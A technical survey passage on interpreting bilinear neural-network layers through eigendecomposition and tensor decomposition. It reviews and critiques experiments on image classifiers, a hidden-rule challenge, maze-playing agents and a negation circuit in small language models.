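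In a classifier, the classes already provide output directions for eigendecomposition. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a short summary of their work, that the difference of two outputs also has a symmetric interaction matrix, so one can decompose what favours one class over another. Deeper inside a language model, the output directions usually have to come from an SAE.

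An analyst who has no features can get output directions from the tensor itself. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into one long row, stack the rows into a table, and take the table's singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD splits any matrix into a ranked sum of products of two vectors. Here each term consists of an output direction, a strength, and a long vector. The long vector folds back into a square interaction matrix, which the analyst can split into eigenvectors as before.

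For a layer of width 512 the table has 262,144 columns, but there is no need to build it. The output directions are the eigenvectors of a 512-by-512 table of inner products between the outputs' interaction matrices. For two hidden units a and b, the inner product of their symmetrised matrices is

½[(wₐ·w_b)(vₐ·v_b) + (wₐ·v_b)(vₐ·w_b)]

and the output map P combines these into the table for the outputs.

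Pearce and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier. The strongest direction roughly separated the digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. They did not find the results much easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit, but they expect the method to be more useful when there are many outputs. Although the method is called "higher-order", it compresses only one side of a three-way array, which is an ordinary truncated SVD in the terms of *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. A full higher-order SVD also finds shared input directions. According to the survey, the vectors it finds are not directly interpretable, because one can mix them and adjust the rest of the decomposition to compensate, leaving the tensor unchanged.

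### Where exact parts fail to explain

Eigenvectors have to be orthogonal, but useful patterns often overlap. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an output adds up two detectors, (a·x)² + (b·x)². The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, so the analyst sees the sum and difference of the detectors but neither detector itself. *Weight-based Decomposition* warns that the method may divide one feature among several eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues expect the orthogonality constraint to do the most harm when many eigenvalues are large, since each new eigenvector must then be orthogonal to many others.

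When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. For the output x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. At (3, 1), the coordinate axes split the output of 10 into 9 and 1, while the diagonals split it into 8 and 2. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can turn the eigenvectors a long way. If Q has eigenvalues 1.01 and 0.99 along the axes, adding 0.05 to its off-diagonal entries turns the eigenvectors by 39 degrees, and an analyst who had named them would have to rename them. The worked example does not have this problem, because its eigenvalues, 0.5 and −0.5, have opposite signs.

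Superposition can make eigenvalues exactly equal. For example, suppose a small network arranges five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, and an output sums the squares of all five readings. The total is 2.5|x|², so both eigenvalues are 2.5 and every direction is an eigenvector. The eigendecomposition can't identify the five features, and neither can any other analysis of Q, because the output depends only on the length of x.

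Components of different outputs overlap too. The eigenvectors for the digit 3 are orthogonal to each other but not to those for the digit 8. Ten digits with 512 eigenvectors each give 5,120 directions in a 512-dimensional space, so a pattern useful for several digits can appear in several of their lists, slightly changed each time. Changing an input along one eigenvector therefore also changes other outputs. Adding up the lists to recover the whole layer requires a correction, the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of output directions, so that similar output directions are not counted more than once.

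This decomposition depends on the output direction u. *Weight-based Decomposition* first used the output direction for the word "swim" in a one-layer language model and found eigenvectors for grammatical patterns that suit any verb. The paper then kept the same weights but subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat", from the "swim" direction. The new eigenvectors responded to more specific patterns, such as an aquatic animal as the subject of the sentence.

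A classifier's predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, which is a good reason to decompose those differences instead of the individual scores. Adding the same matrix to every class's Q can change the eigenvectors, but it doesn't change the predictions. Suppose class A has the score (x₁ + x₂)² and class B has x₁² + x₂². Decomposing A alone gives one component, which suggests that the network predicts A when x₁ + x₂ is large. But A minus B is 2x₁x₂, so the network predicts A when the two inputs have the same sign.

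Even with a sensible u, reading one component at a time can mislead. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the images that most strongly activate the top positive component for the digit 1 are all 4s. A negative component that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the positive component's effect on the output. Someone who looked only at the positive component would conclude that the network confuses 4s with 1s.

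### Products of vectors and Kruskal's condition

An eigendecomposition handles one output at a time. The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition splits the whole tensor at once, into a sum of products of vectors. If bₖᵢⱼ is the weight on xᵢxⱼ in output k, then

bₖᵢⱼ = Σᵣ pᵣₖ wᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ

Term r multiplies the dot products wᵣ·x and vᵣ·x and adds the result to the output along pᵣ. The vectors need not be orthogonal. A bilinear layer already has this form, with one term per hidden unit, so the question is whether a different set of terms would work equally well.

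For a single matrix, other terms always exist once the rank is 2 or more. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, contrasts this with three-way arrays, for which Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that the terms can be unique apart from their order and scaling. His condition uses a strict kind of rank. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that every choice of k of them is linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2. Replacing the last with (2, 0) lowers it to 1, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) are parallel. An R-term decomposition is unique if the Kruskal ranks of its three sets of vectors satisfy

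k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2

A single output with two or more terms can never meet this condition, because its weights are plain numbers, so k_P is at most 1, and the other two ranks are at most R. Two outputs can be enough. Suppose we add a second output, (a·x)² + 3(b·x)², to the earlier example with overlapping detectors a and b. There are two terms and all three ranks are 2, so the condition holds with 6 on each side. The proof by Rhodes also suggests how to find the terms. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the interaction matrices of the two outputs, the eigenvectors of Q₂Q₁⁻¹ are a and b, with eigenvalues 1 and 3. The different weights in the second output make it possible to recover a and b, which the first output alone does not determine.

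A bilinear layer complicates this, because its function determines only the symmetric tensor. In that tensor a product such as x₁x₂ counts as two terms with the same output vector, which lowers k_P to 1. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that uniqueness requires Kruskal ranks of at least 2. And the split into squares is indeed not unique, since for any t other than zero

x₁x₂ = ¼(tx₁ + x₂/t)² − ¼(tx₁ − x₂/t)²

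At the input (3, 1), t = 2 gives 10.56 and −7.56 instead of 4 and −1. The eigenvectors correspond to t = 1, the only choice, up to sign, that makes the two directions orthogonal. The values 4 and −1 therefore depend on the convention of using orthogonal directions. A block term decomposition could keep the product in one term by allowing each term a small matrix instead of a single pair of vectors. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes this method as a middle way between CP and the full higher-order methods. It has its own uniqueness conditions, but it requires more settings and is harder to fit.

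Size is another obstacle. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, no Kruskal rank can exceed 512, so the condition covers at most 767 terms, but the language model discussed earlier has 2,048 hidden units per layer. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) shows that the guarantee is simplest when the vectors in each of the three sets are linearly independent, but this allows no more terms than dimensions and so excludes superposition. Larger decompositions may still be unique, because Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives a broader criterion based on ordinary rank. Neither result guarantees that the terms are meaningful.

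CP decompositions are also hard to compute. Finding the smallest exact number of terms is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* adds that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist, and that this problem is not limited to rare tensors. A fit can keep improving while two of its terms grow without limit and nearly cancel, much as the two squares above do when t grows. Eigenvectors have neither problem, which is a large part of their appeal.

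Pearce and colleagues suggest another way to relax orthogonality, by applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor. SAEs belong to the same family of methods, but they learn from activations, and this method would learn from weights. It would look for a set of directions, perhaps more than the input has dimensions, such that each output needs only a few interactions among them. A method that minimized the number of interactions would use the single pair x₁, x₂ instead of two squares. Pearce and colleagues report no experiment with this approach. It would lose some advantages of eigenvectors, because somebody has to choose how strongly to reward sparsity, the fit may leave an error, and two runs may find different dictionaries.

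*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) provides some evidence that sparse descriptions exist. It reports that, in a three-layer image classifier, most interaction matrices between the recovered directions are sparse.

### Whether mechanistic explanations are unique

Mathematicians also call the uniqueness of a tensor decomposition "specific identifiability", according to *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018). In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability likewise determine a single explanation. They used ordinary networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

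One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They tested whether changing a variable in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

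The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This loosely resembles Kruskal's result, where additional outputs can rule out alternative decompositions, though the two kinds of explanation are too different for a close comparison.

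Bilinear layers remove one source of ambiguity. On inputs of 0 and 1, XOR equals both (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so testing a network on those four inputs can't show which formula it uses. The formulas give different values elsewhere, such as 4 and 2 at (2, 0), so their tensors differ, and a bilinear layer's weights show which one it uses. There is still more than one way to divide the function into parts, as with the squares that depend on t.

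Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This answer only partly helps with exact decompositions, because they all predict the output perfectly and so can't be ranked by prediction. The choice has to depend on what somebody wants to do. The product is better for finding out what happens when x₂ is removed, while the eigenvalues are better for bounding the largest possible output for inputs of a given length.

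Several explanations of an output may also be correct because the network uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. The paper takes this as evidence that a model may process examples of the same task by different mechanisms. A bilinear layer has the same components for every input, but different inputs can rely on different components, so averaging over the data may hide these separate mechanisms.

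### Checks on a decomposition

An exact reconstruction test keeps every component, sums the terms for a few thousand random inputs, and compares the total with the layer's own output. The two should agree up to rounding error. Random inputs work better than real data here because real data may never include the directions where a mistake would show up. The usual mistakes are forgetting a bias or folding in the output map twice. Passing shows only that the code is right. After truncation, it helps to report both the share of Σλᵢ² that remains and the model's accuracy or loss on real data, because a component with a large eigenvalue can contribute little on that data.

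Random matrices have large eigenvalues too. If a symmetric matrix of size d has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation s, nearly all its eigenvalues lie between −2s√d and 2s√d. For d = 512 and s = 0.01, the limits are about ±0.45, so an eigenvalue of 0.3 would be unremarkable. Pearce and colleagues plotted a random-matrix baseline for their negation circuit, and the two eigenvalues mentioned above were clear outliers. An untrained layer of the same shape is a useful second baseline because a narrow layer looks low-rank even before training. With m hidden units, the symmetrised Q has at most 2m nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the weights are.

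**Stability across seeds.** One can test stability by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and comparing the eigenvectors. The networks' internal coordinates differ, so the eigenvectors have to be compared in a space that all the networks share, such as the pixels, and their signs should be ignored. Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors of the same rank and got cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one in digit classifiers. *Weight-based Decomposition* instead looked for the best match among all eigenvectors of the other network, which is more lenient and needs a chance baseline. Where eigenvalues are nearly equal, it is fairer to compare the spaces the eigenvectors span, since the individual vectors may rotate freely. To compare whole layers, one can use the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which is computed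 from the weights and ignores differences such as a swap of W and V.

**Intervention.** Adding s·v to the input, where v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, changes the chosen output by exactly

λ(2s(v·x) + s²)

and leaves its other components alone. In the worked example, moving from (3, 1) to (4, 2) raises the output from 3 to 8, and the formula gives the same 5. Other outputs may change as well, because their eigenvectors overlap with v. To target one eigenvector among several, Pearce and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which provides a change that one eigenvector registers and the others in the set do not. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the change (1, −0.75) has a reading of 1 on a and 0 on b. It doesn't look much like a, and their masks for digits don't look like digits either. They compared each mask with the same mask after randomly shuffling its pixels, and the real masks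 reduced the classifier's accuracy considerably more.

The algebra guarantees the size of the effect within the layer, so confirming it is only weak evidence that the analyst has understood the component. A better test is to check predictions based on the analyst's description. If a component is supposed to detect the top stroke of a 5, then erasing that stroke from images should lower the component's activation and reduce the score for 5 by about the amount the component contributed. Erasing the bottom curve should not lower the activation.

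## Tests on image classifiers and game-playing agents

Image classifiers are a convenient first test for eigenvector components because analysts can display the components as pictures and say what they resemble. The tests that changed a network or its input and measured the effect were more useful, because resemblance is partly a matter of opinion.

### Strokes and edges

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Each network has a linear map from the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a linear map to ten class scores. Because the first map is linear, researchers can easily convert an eigenvector of the bilinear layer back into a pattern of pixels.

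The interaction matrix for the digit 5 has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are far from zero. The two strongest positive components match the 5's horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match its bottom part. The negative components are less intuitive and mostly match shapes that suggest another digit, such as an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. For the digit 4, the strongest negative component matches a pattern that would turn the 4 into a 9. Some components, such as the second positive one for 6, cover a whole digit instead of one stroke.

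On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest components pick out edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. They can do this whichever side of the edge is brighter, because each component's reading is squared. For example, if a component has weight 1 on one pixel and −1 on its neighbour, its squared reading is 1 when either pixel is 1 and the other is 0, but 0 when both are 1.

The strongest components from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, which tended to rise with the size of the network. At 0.8, one component accounts for 64% of the squared length of the other, and at 0.9 it accounts for 81%. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so chance does not explain the agreement. However, random patterns are a weak baseline, because any two patterns shaped like a 5 overlap. Comparing each component with the average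 image of its digit would show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

Keeping only a handful of components per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, or about one image in the test set of 10,000. A few dozen patterns therefore account for nearly all of the network's decisions. The scores themselves may have changed more, since accuracy depends only on which score is highest.

Pearce and colleagues also used the components to explain how the network classified two images. It misclassified a 2 with a flat top and a straight, steep stroke as a 7. The components for 2 respond to a curved top and a line along the bottom, and the image had only part of each. Its straight strokes activated the top component for 7 more strongly. The other image was a badly drawn 5, which the network classified correctly. The positive components for 5, 6 and 8 were about equally active on it, but the negative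 components for 5 subtracted the least, so 5 got the highest score.

These explanations are specific enough to test. For example, bending the top stroke of the 2 should raise its score for 2 and lower its score for 7. Pearce and colleagues did not report such a test, and they concede that their explanations are generally harder for people to understand than those of other methods.

### Similar pictures from a layer that is not bilinear

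How much does a convincing picture prove about a decomposition? Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, provide some evidence, though they had a different aim. They wanted a gated layer that performs better than a bilinear one but has weights that are just as readable. Their gate function, SQS, is

f(z) = (z − c·sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5

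where sgn(z) is 1 or −1, the sign of z. A bilinear layer would pass z through unchanged. SQS turns 0.1 into about 0.09, 1 into 0.66 and 10 into 1.67, and its output never reaches 2. The layer is therefore close to bilinear only when the gate's input is small.

Abohwo and Mosen applied the same eigendecomposition to this layer's weights. The decomposition leaves out the gate function, so the components do not add up to the layer's output. Yet the top components look like digits and clothes, and the most important have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. That is higher than the similarity Pearce and colleagues found between two bilinear networks, although the training settings differed.

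An analyst therefore can't tell from the pictures whether a decomposition is exact. The result is encouraging for reading the weights of other gated layers, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence for bilinear layers in particular. Exactness still matters for predicting outputs and proving limits on the error.

The same paper compares the accuracy of several gates in two-layer networks, averaged over five runs. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

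| Gate function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% |
| SQS | 97.85% | 86.16% |
| SwiGLU | 97.80% | 86.77% |
| GELU | 97.89% | 86.81% |

Choosing a bilinear network over a SwiGLU network hardly affects accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the bilinear network misclassified about 216 more of the 10,000 test images than the SwiGLU network. All the networks used the same training settings, so tuning each kind separately could change the gap.

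### Recovering a hidden rule

Nobody knows in advance which patterns a correct explanation of an ordinary MNIST classifier should contain, but this problem doesn't arise when the labels follow a known rule. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes a task of this kind that he set in February 2023. He labelled the MNIST images True or False by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged other researchers to recover the rule from the network. An image was True if it was similar enough to one particular image of a 1 or to the same image with black and white swapped.

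Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found the rule during a hackathon. They plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer and saw that the images lay along the two arms of a V. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and many of these looked like a 1 or its negative. Casper had supplied an image of a 1 as a hint. This image lay at the tip of one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.

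To test their explanation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image, which should have had the same effect if the explanation was correct. After the replacements, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper confirmed the solution.

Pearce and colleagues trained their own bilinear network, with biases, on the same task and decomposed the difference between its True and False scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The large eigenvalue's eigenvector resembled the target image. Images close to the target match the eigenvector's positive pixels, and images close to the target's negative match its negative pixels, so both have a large squared dot product with it. Two weaker components seemed to fit accidents of the training data and disappeared with more regularisation.

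The decomposition recovered the rule from the weights without data or hints. But Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work on Casper's original network, so they did not solve his challenge. They also knew the rule before they looked at the eigenvector.

The rule also suits the method unusually well. Let t be the target image and let s = x·(t − ½), which is high for images like the target and low for images like its negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that labelling an image False when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and True otherwise, matches 96.2% of the original network's labels. The middle of that range is −12,533.5 and half its width is 4,771.5, so an image is True when

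(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

The left side is the square of a linear function of the input plus a bias, which a bilinear layer can compute with one hidden unit. The threshold is a constant, which biases can also supply. This explains why one component was enough and why the network needed biases. A rule such as "True if the digit contains a closed loop" has no such simple form, and testing the method on such rules would give better evidence of how often it works.

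This is also the closest any of these studies came to comparing how well people understand bilinear and ordinary networks. The comparison is unfair because the two teams studied different networks and only one team had to discover the answer. A fair test would give analysts both kinds of network, trained on rules the analysts don't know, and measure how many rules they recover and how long it takes.

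### Masks that change the prediction

Pearce and colleagues showed that eigenvectors can be used to change a classifier's decisions. They built masks from the eigenvectors, each a fixed pattern that can be added to any image and is meant to make the network classify the image as a chosen digit. Computing a mask does not require running the network. The masks lowered accuracy more than shuffled versions did and made the network choose the intended digit more often. They worked even on a network trained with noise to make it more robust.

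A shuffled mask has the same pixel values as the original but none of its shape, so the comparison rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The comparison doesn't show that people understand the components, because a computer can construct the masks without anyone interpreting an eigenvector. The same kind of attack is possible on a purely linear classifier, where adding a multiple of one class's weights to the image raises that class's score.

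A second kind of mask is better evidence about the pictures. In a network trained without regularisation, eigenvectors put weight on edge pixels, which suggests that the network would react to marks there. Pearce and colleagues confirmed this with masks that covered only edge pixels active in less than 1% of the images, and they note that one could even draw such a mask by hand. Here a person could look at a component, predict a specific mistake and cause it.

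### Genes instead of pixels

*Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis*, an undated blog post, applies the method to biology. Its main example is a network with one bilinear layer that classifies cells from the developing mouse pancreas by the activity of 10,000 genes. Each entry of an eigenvector corresponds to a named gene, so an analyst can list the genes with the largest weights and look up their functions. The first component for beta cells, which secrete insulin, clearly separated them from other cells and included genes that biologists already use to identify them.

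The network reached about 90% accuracy on held-out cells, but only about 40% on delta cells. The post leaves open whether the network or the human labels are wrong. The researcher also trained networks to predict how far a cell had developed, and to predict which drug and dose a cell had received. The researcher describes the results as exploratory and warns that the weights reflect statistical associations, not demonstrated causes.

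The post incorrectly folds the output map P into W and V separately, which replaces P(Wx ⊙ Vx) with a different function, (PWx) ⊙ (PVx). If two hidden units compute x₁² and x₂² and the output adds them, the layer computes x₁² + x₂², but the post's formula gives (x₁ + x₂)². The code behind the results may handle this step correctly, but if it follows the formula, the gene lists do not describe the trained network.

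### From one layer to several

The networks decomposed by Pearce and colleagues and in the blog post have one bilinear layer between inputs and outputs that people already understand. Each component connects pixels or genes directly to a named class, so there are no intermediate features to identify. Deeper networks lack this advantage. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* reports that the one-layer approach can't be reused unchanged in its three-layer classifier of street numbers, which reached about 85% test accuracy. The analysis still produced readable digits because the early layers were dominated by linear terms, so patterns could be traced back through them to the pixels. This might not work in a network with more nonlinear early layers.

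Game-playing agents are a harder test because they have more layers and choose a series of actions. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents played ProcGen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels.

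They started from IMPALA, a convolutional network often used for such games, and removed some of its layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. The image has several channels, which are like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph, except that the network learns what each one represents. Oozeer and colleagues replaced each filter followed by ReLU with the product of two filters:

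output = (u·p)(v·p)

Here p lists the numbers in a small patch of the image, across all channels. With 3 by 3 patches and 32 channels, for example, p has 288 numbers. The output is quadratic in p, so each output channel has a 288 by 288 interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors are also filters. The same components apply at every position. The fully connected layer was made bilinear in the same way, and the resulting network is called Bimpala.

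Oozeer and colleagues compared Bimpala with an equally simplified ReLU network on the easy levels of four games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and DodgeBall. Bimpala matched and sometimes exceeded the ReLU network's scores, and it generally learned faster, but its estimates of future reward were less accurate. The scores are given as learning curves, without a table of final values. Since both networks were simplified, the comparison doesn't show whether a bilinear version would perform as well as the full IMPALA.

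### Looking for the cheese

In the Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. To find out how the agent represents the cheese, Oozeer and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one property from a network's activations. The probes had to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. The probes' F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cheeses found, and a perfect score is 100%.

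| Activations the probe used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 99.88% |
| Outputs of the six residual blocks | 99.88–100% |
| Bilinear convolutions inside those blocks | 0–69.07% |
| Bilinear fully connected layer | 68.36% |
| Action scores | 81.20% |

Each residual block adds the output of its convolution to its input, so the low scores inside the blocks suggest that most of the information about the cheese bypasses those convolutions. The high scores elsewhere are less impressive than they look, because the cheese is visible in the image and always in the same place. The scores therefore do not show that the probes detect the cheese's position rather than just its presence.

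A probe on a convolutional layer has a weight for every channel at every position. Oozeer and colleagues arranged these weights in a table with one row per channel and one column per position, and took its singular value decomposition. For example, with two channels and three positions, a table with rows (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is the product of a channel pattern, (2, 1), and a spatial pattern, (0, 1, 0). This probe responds to a 2:1 mixture of the channels at the middle position. A real probe's table is a sum of several such products. The strongest product accounted for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 to reach 90%.

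The channel pattern can then serve as the output direction for the bilinear convolution just before the probe, which gives an interaction matrix to decompose. Oozeer and colleagues did this for the strongest channel pattern and compared the filters' activations in matching mazes with and without cheese. The top positive filter responded most strongly to the cheese, but also to other parts of the maze. The top negative filter cancelled much of the response to those other parts, leaving the response to the cheese. This is a plausible account of a cheese detector, though it covers only the part of the probe that explains 30% of the variance.

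### What the agent needs to solve a maze

To find out which components affect behaviour, Oozeer and colleagues removed different sets of them and let the agent play 20 fixed mazes, with at most 200 steps in each. Removing all the components of the last convolution made the agent slower, but it still solved the mazes. Removing all the components of every convolution made it fail. Keeping one component per channel in every convolution let it succeed after some wrong moves, and keeping two let it play as well as before.

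Each output channel is a single product of two filters, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping two components per channel therefore preserves the whole layer, and the agent's play cannot change. The result with one component is more informative, because the agent still reached the cheese even though a single component can only push a channel's output in one direction.

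Another test examined the fully connected layer just before the action scores. The actions' interaction matrices had many sizeable eigenvalues, but keeping only the top component for each action preserved a success rate near 100%. Here the algebra does not guarantee the result, so it is better evidence that a few components can be enough. However, the sample was only 20 mazes, and even an agent that solved all of them could have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

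Oozeer and colleagues say their results demonstrate that the probes are causally relevant. The removal tests do not support this, because they removed components of the network's ordinary channels and of its action scores and did not target the cheese detector. Comparing mazes with and without cheese shows that the filters respond to cheese, but not that the agent uses them to find it. A direct test would remove the components that feed the probe and check whether the mouse still heads for the cheese.

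The researchers were more cautious about interpreting the weights without data, which they found very difficult. Looking at the inputs that most strongly activated an eigenvector usually did not help either. The filters in the cheese detector were clearly interpretable because a probe trained on labelled mazes had already supplied the direction to analyse.

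## Tests on language models

In a digit classifier, analysts can decompose the output direction for each of the ten class scores. The output of a middle layer in a language model is a vector of several hundred numbers that later layers process further, and nobody knows in advance which directions in it are meaningful, so Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders. They found that one or two eigenvector components often track a feature's activation well, although this depends heavily on how long the autoencoder has trained.

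### Output directions from autoencoders

The final layer of a language model is easier to analyse than a middle layer, because every word in the vocabulary has a direction that raises its score. One could also use these directions in a middle layer, but they would capture only its direct effect on the next word, not its effects through later layers. The singular value decomposition described earlier ranks output directions by strength, but a strong direction may not correspond to anything recognisable in the text.

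Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the vectors that enter a layer and on the vectors that leave it. With dₘ for the decoder direction of input feature m and eₜ for the encoder direction of output feature t, the bilinear tensor rewritten in these features is

cₜₘₙ = Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ eₜₖ bₖᵢⱼ dₘᵢ dₙⱼ

Here bₖᵢⱼ is the weight on xᵢxⱼ in the layer's k-th output. If yₘ is the activation of input feature m, output feature t has the activation

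zₜ = ReLU(Σₘ Σₙ cₜₘₙ yₘ yₙ)

The eigenvectors for an output feature depend only on eₜ and the layer's weights, but the input features help to label them.

The formula leaves out a step in which these autoencoders keep only the 30 largest latents at each position in the text and set the others to zero. A latent can therefore be inactive even when its sum is positive.

### A circuit for negation

Pearce and colleagues examined two output features in detail, both from layer 4 of their 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. Both features respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises those of "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The researchers call them the not-good and not-bad features. Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

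The not-good feature activates when a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature occur together. For example, if a story has gone badly, the model might predict "bad" as the next word. If the current word is "not", "good" fits better, and the circuit switches the prediction to "good".

The features in the 15 strongest interactions include negation and negative-sentiment features, which have large positive weights with each other but almost none with themselves. The output is therefore close to the product of their two strengths, which is zero if either is zero, so Pearce and colleagues describe the circuit as an AND operation. There is also a positive-sentiment feature, whose interaction with negation has the opposite sign and so lowers the not-good activation. All 15 interactions are much larger than is typical for this output feature, where interactions between different features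 have a standard deviation of 0.004.

The eigenvectors also describe this circuit. Its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sentiment feature has a reading of 1 on both corresponding eigenvectors and the negation feature has readings of 1 and −1.

| Active features | Positive component | Negative component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
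| Negation only | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |

Either feature alone produces two components that nearly cancel, just as the two squares did for x₁x₂. Together, the features double the reading on the positive eigenvector and remove the reading on the negative one. In the real model the readings are less tidy, but the features do form clusters in this arrangement. (One sentence in the paper calls the sentiment features positive, which appears to be a slip.)

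Pearce and colleagues also compared the clusters with two directions obtained without the input autoencoder: the difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input for a text containing only the word "not". Both fell where the matching clusters did. This agreement supports the labels better than lists of texts that activate each feature, because the comparison could have shown that the labels were wrong.

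The approximation that uses only the two outlying components has a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature overall and 0.76 when the feature is active. A linear fit would therefore explain about 44% and 58% of the variance, so much of the feature's behaviour comes from the other components or from the competition between latents.

The paper acknowledges that this circuit was cherry-picked, so it shows that a readable circuit can exist, but not that such circuits are common. The paper also reports no intervention. Removing the two components and checking whether the model still prefers "good" after "not" would show whether the circuit matters to its predictions.

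### How often a few components are enough

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the negation circuit was unusual by measuring many output features in three bilinear models: the TinyStories model and two models trained on FineWeb, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and compared each output feature's activation with the sum of its top few components.

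The mean correlation was about 0.65 with one component and rose steadily with more. With two components, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the approximation often followed large activations well, and poor correlations occurred mostly where activations were small.

These figures include only the positions where the feature was active. In the TinyStories dictionaries, 30 of 2,048 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is exactly zero at more than 98% of positions. A sum of a few squares is almost never exactly zero, so a correlation over all positions would mostly compare zeros with small nonzero values, which Pearce and colleagues regard as noise. They wanted to know whether a few components explain how strongly an active feature responds.

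Measuring correlation only where a feature is active is sensible, but it leaves out false alarms. Suppose a feature is active at 15 of 1,000 positions, and the approximation matches it perfectly at those 15 but is also large at 50 others. The active-only correlation would be 1, even though most of the approximation's large values would be wrong. An analyst who wants to say when a feature becomes active needs to count those errors too. The negation circuit's lower overall correlation suggests that they are not negligible, though this is only one feature.

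Correlation also ignores scale, so an approximation that is always half the right size would score perfectly. For the digit classifiers, Pearce and colleagues measured how much accuracy the network lost when they dropped components. A similar test here would put the truncated features back into the language model and measure its loss.

### The effect of autoencoder training

The correlations depend strongly on the autoencoder that supplies the output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the output of layer 12 in their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They approximated each feature with its top two components. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's output, with 1 meaning no damage.

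| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

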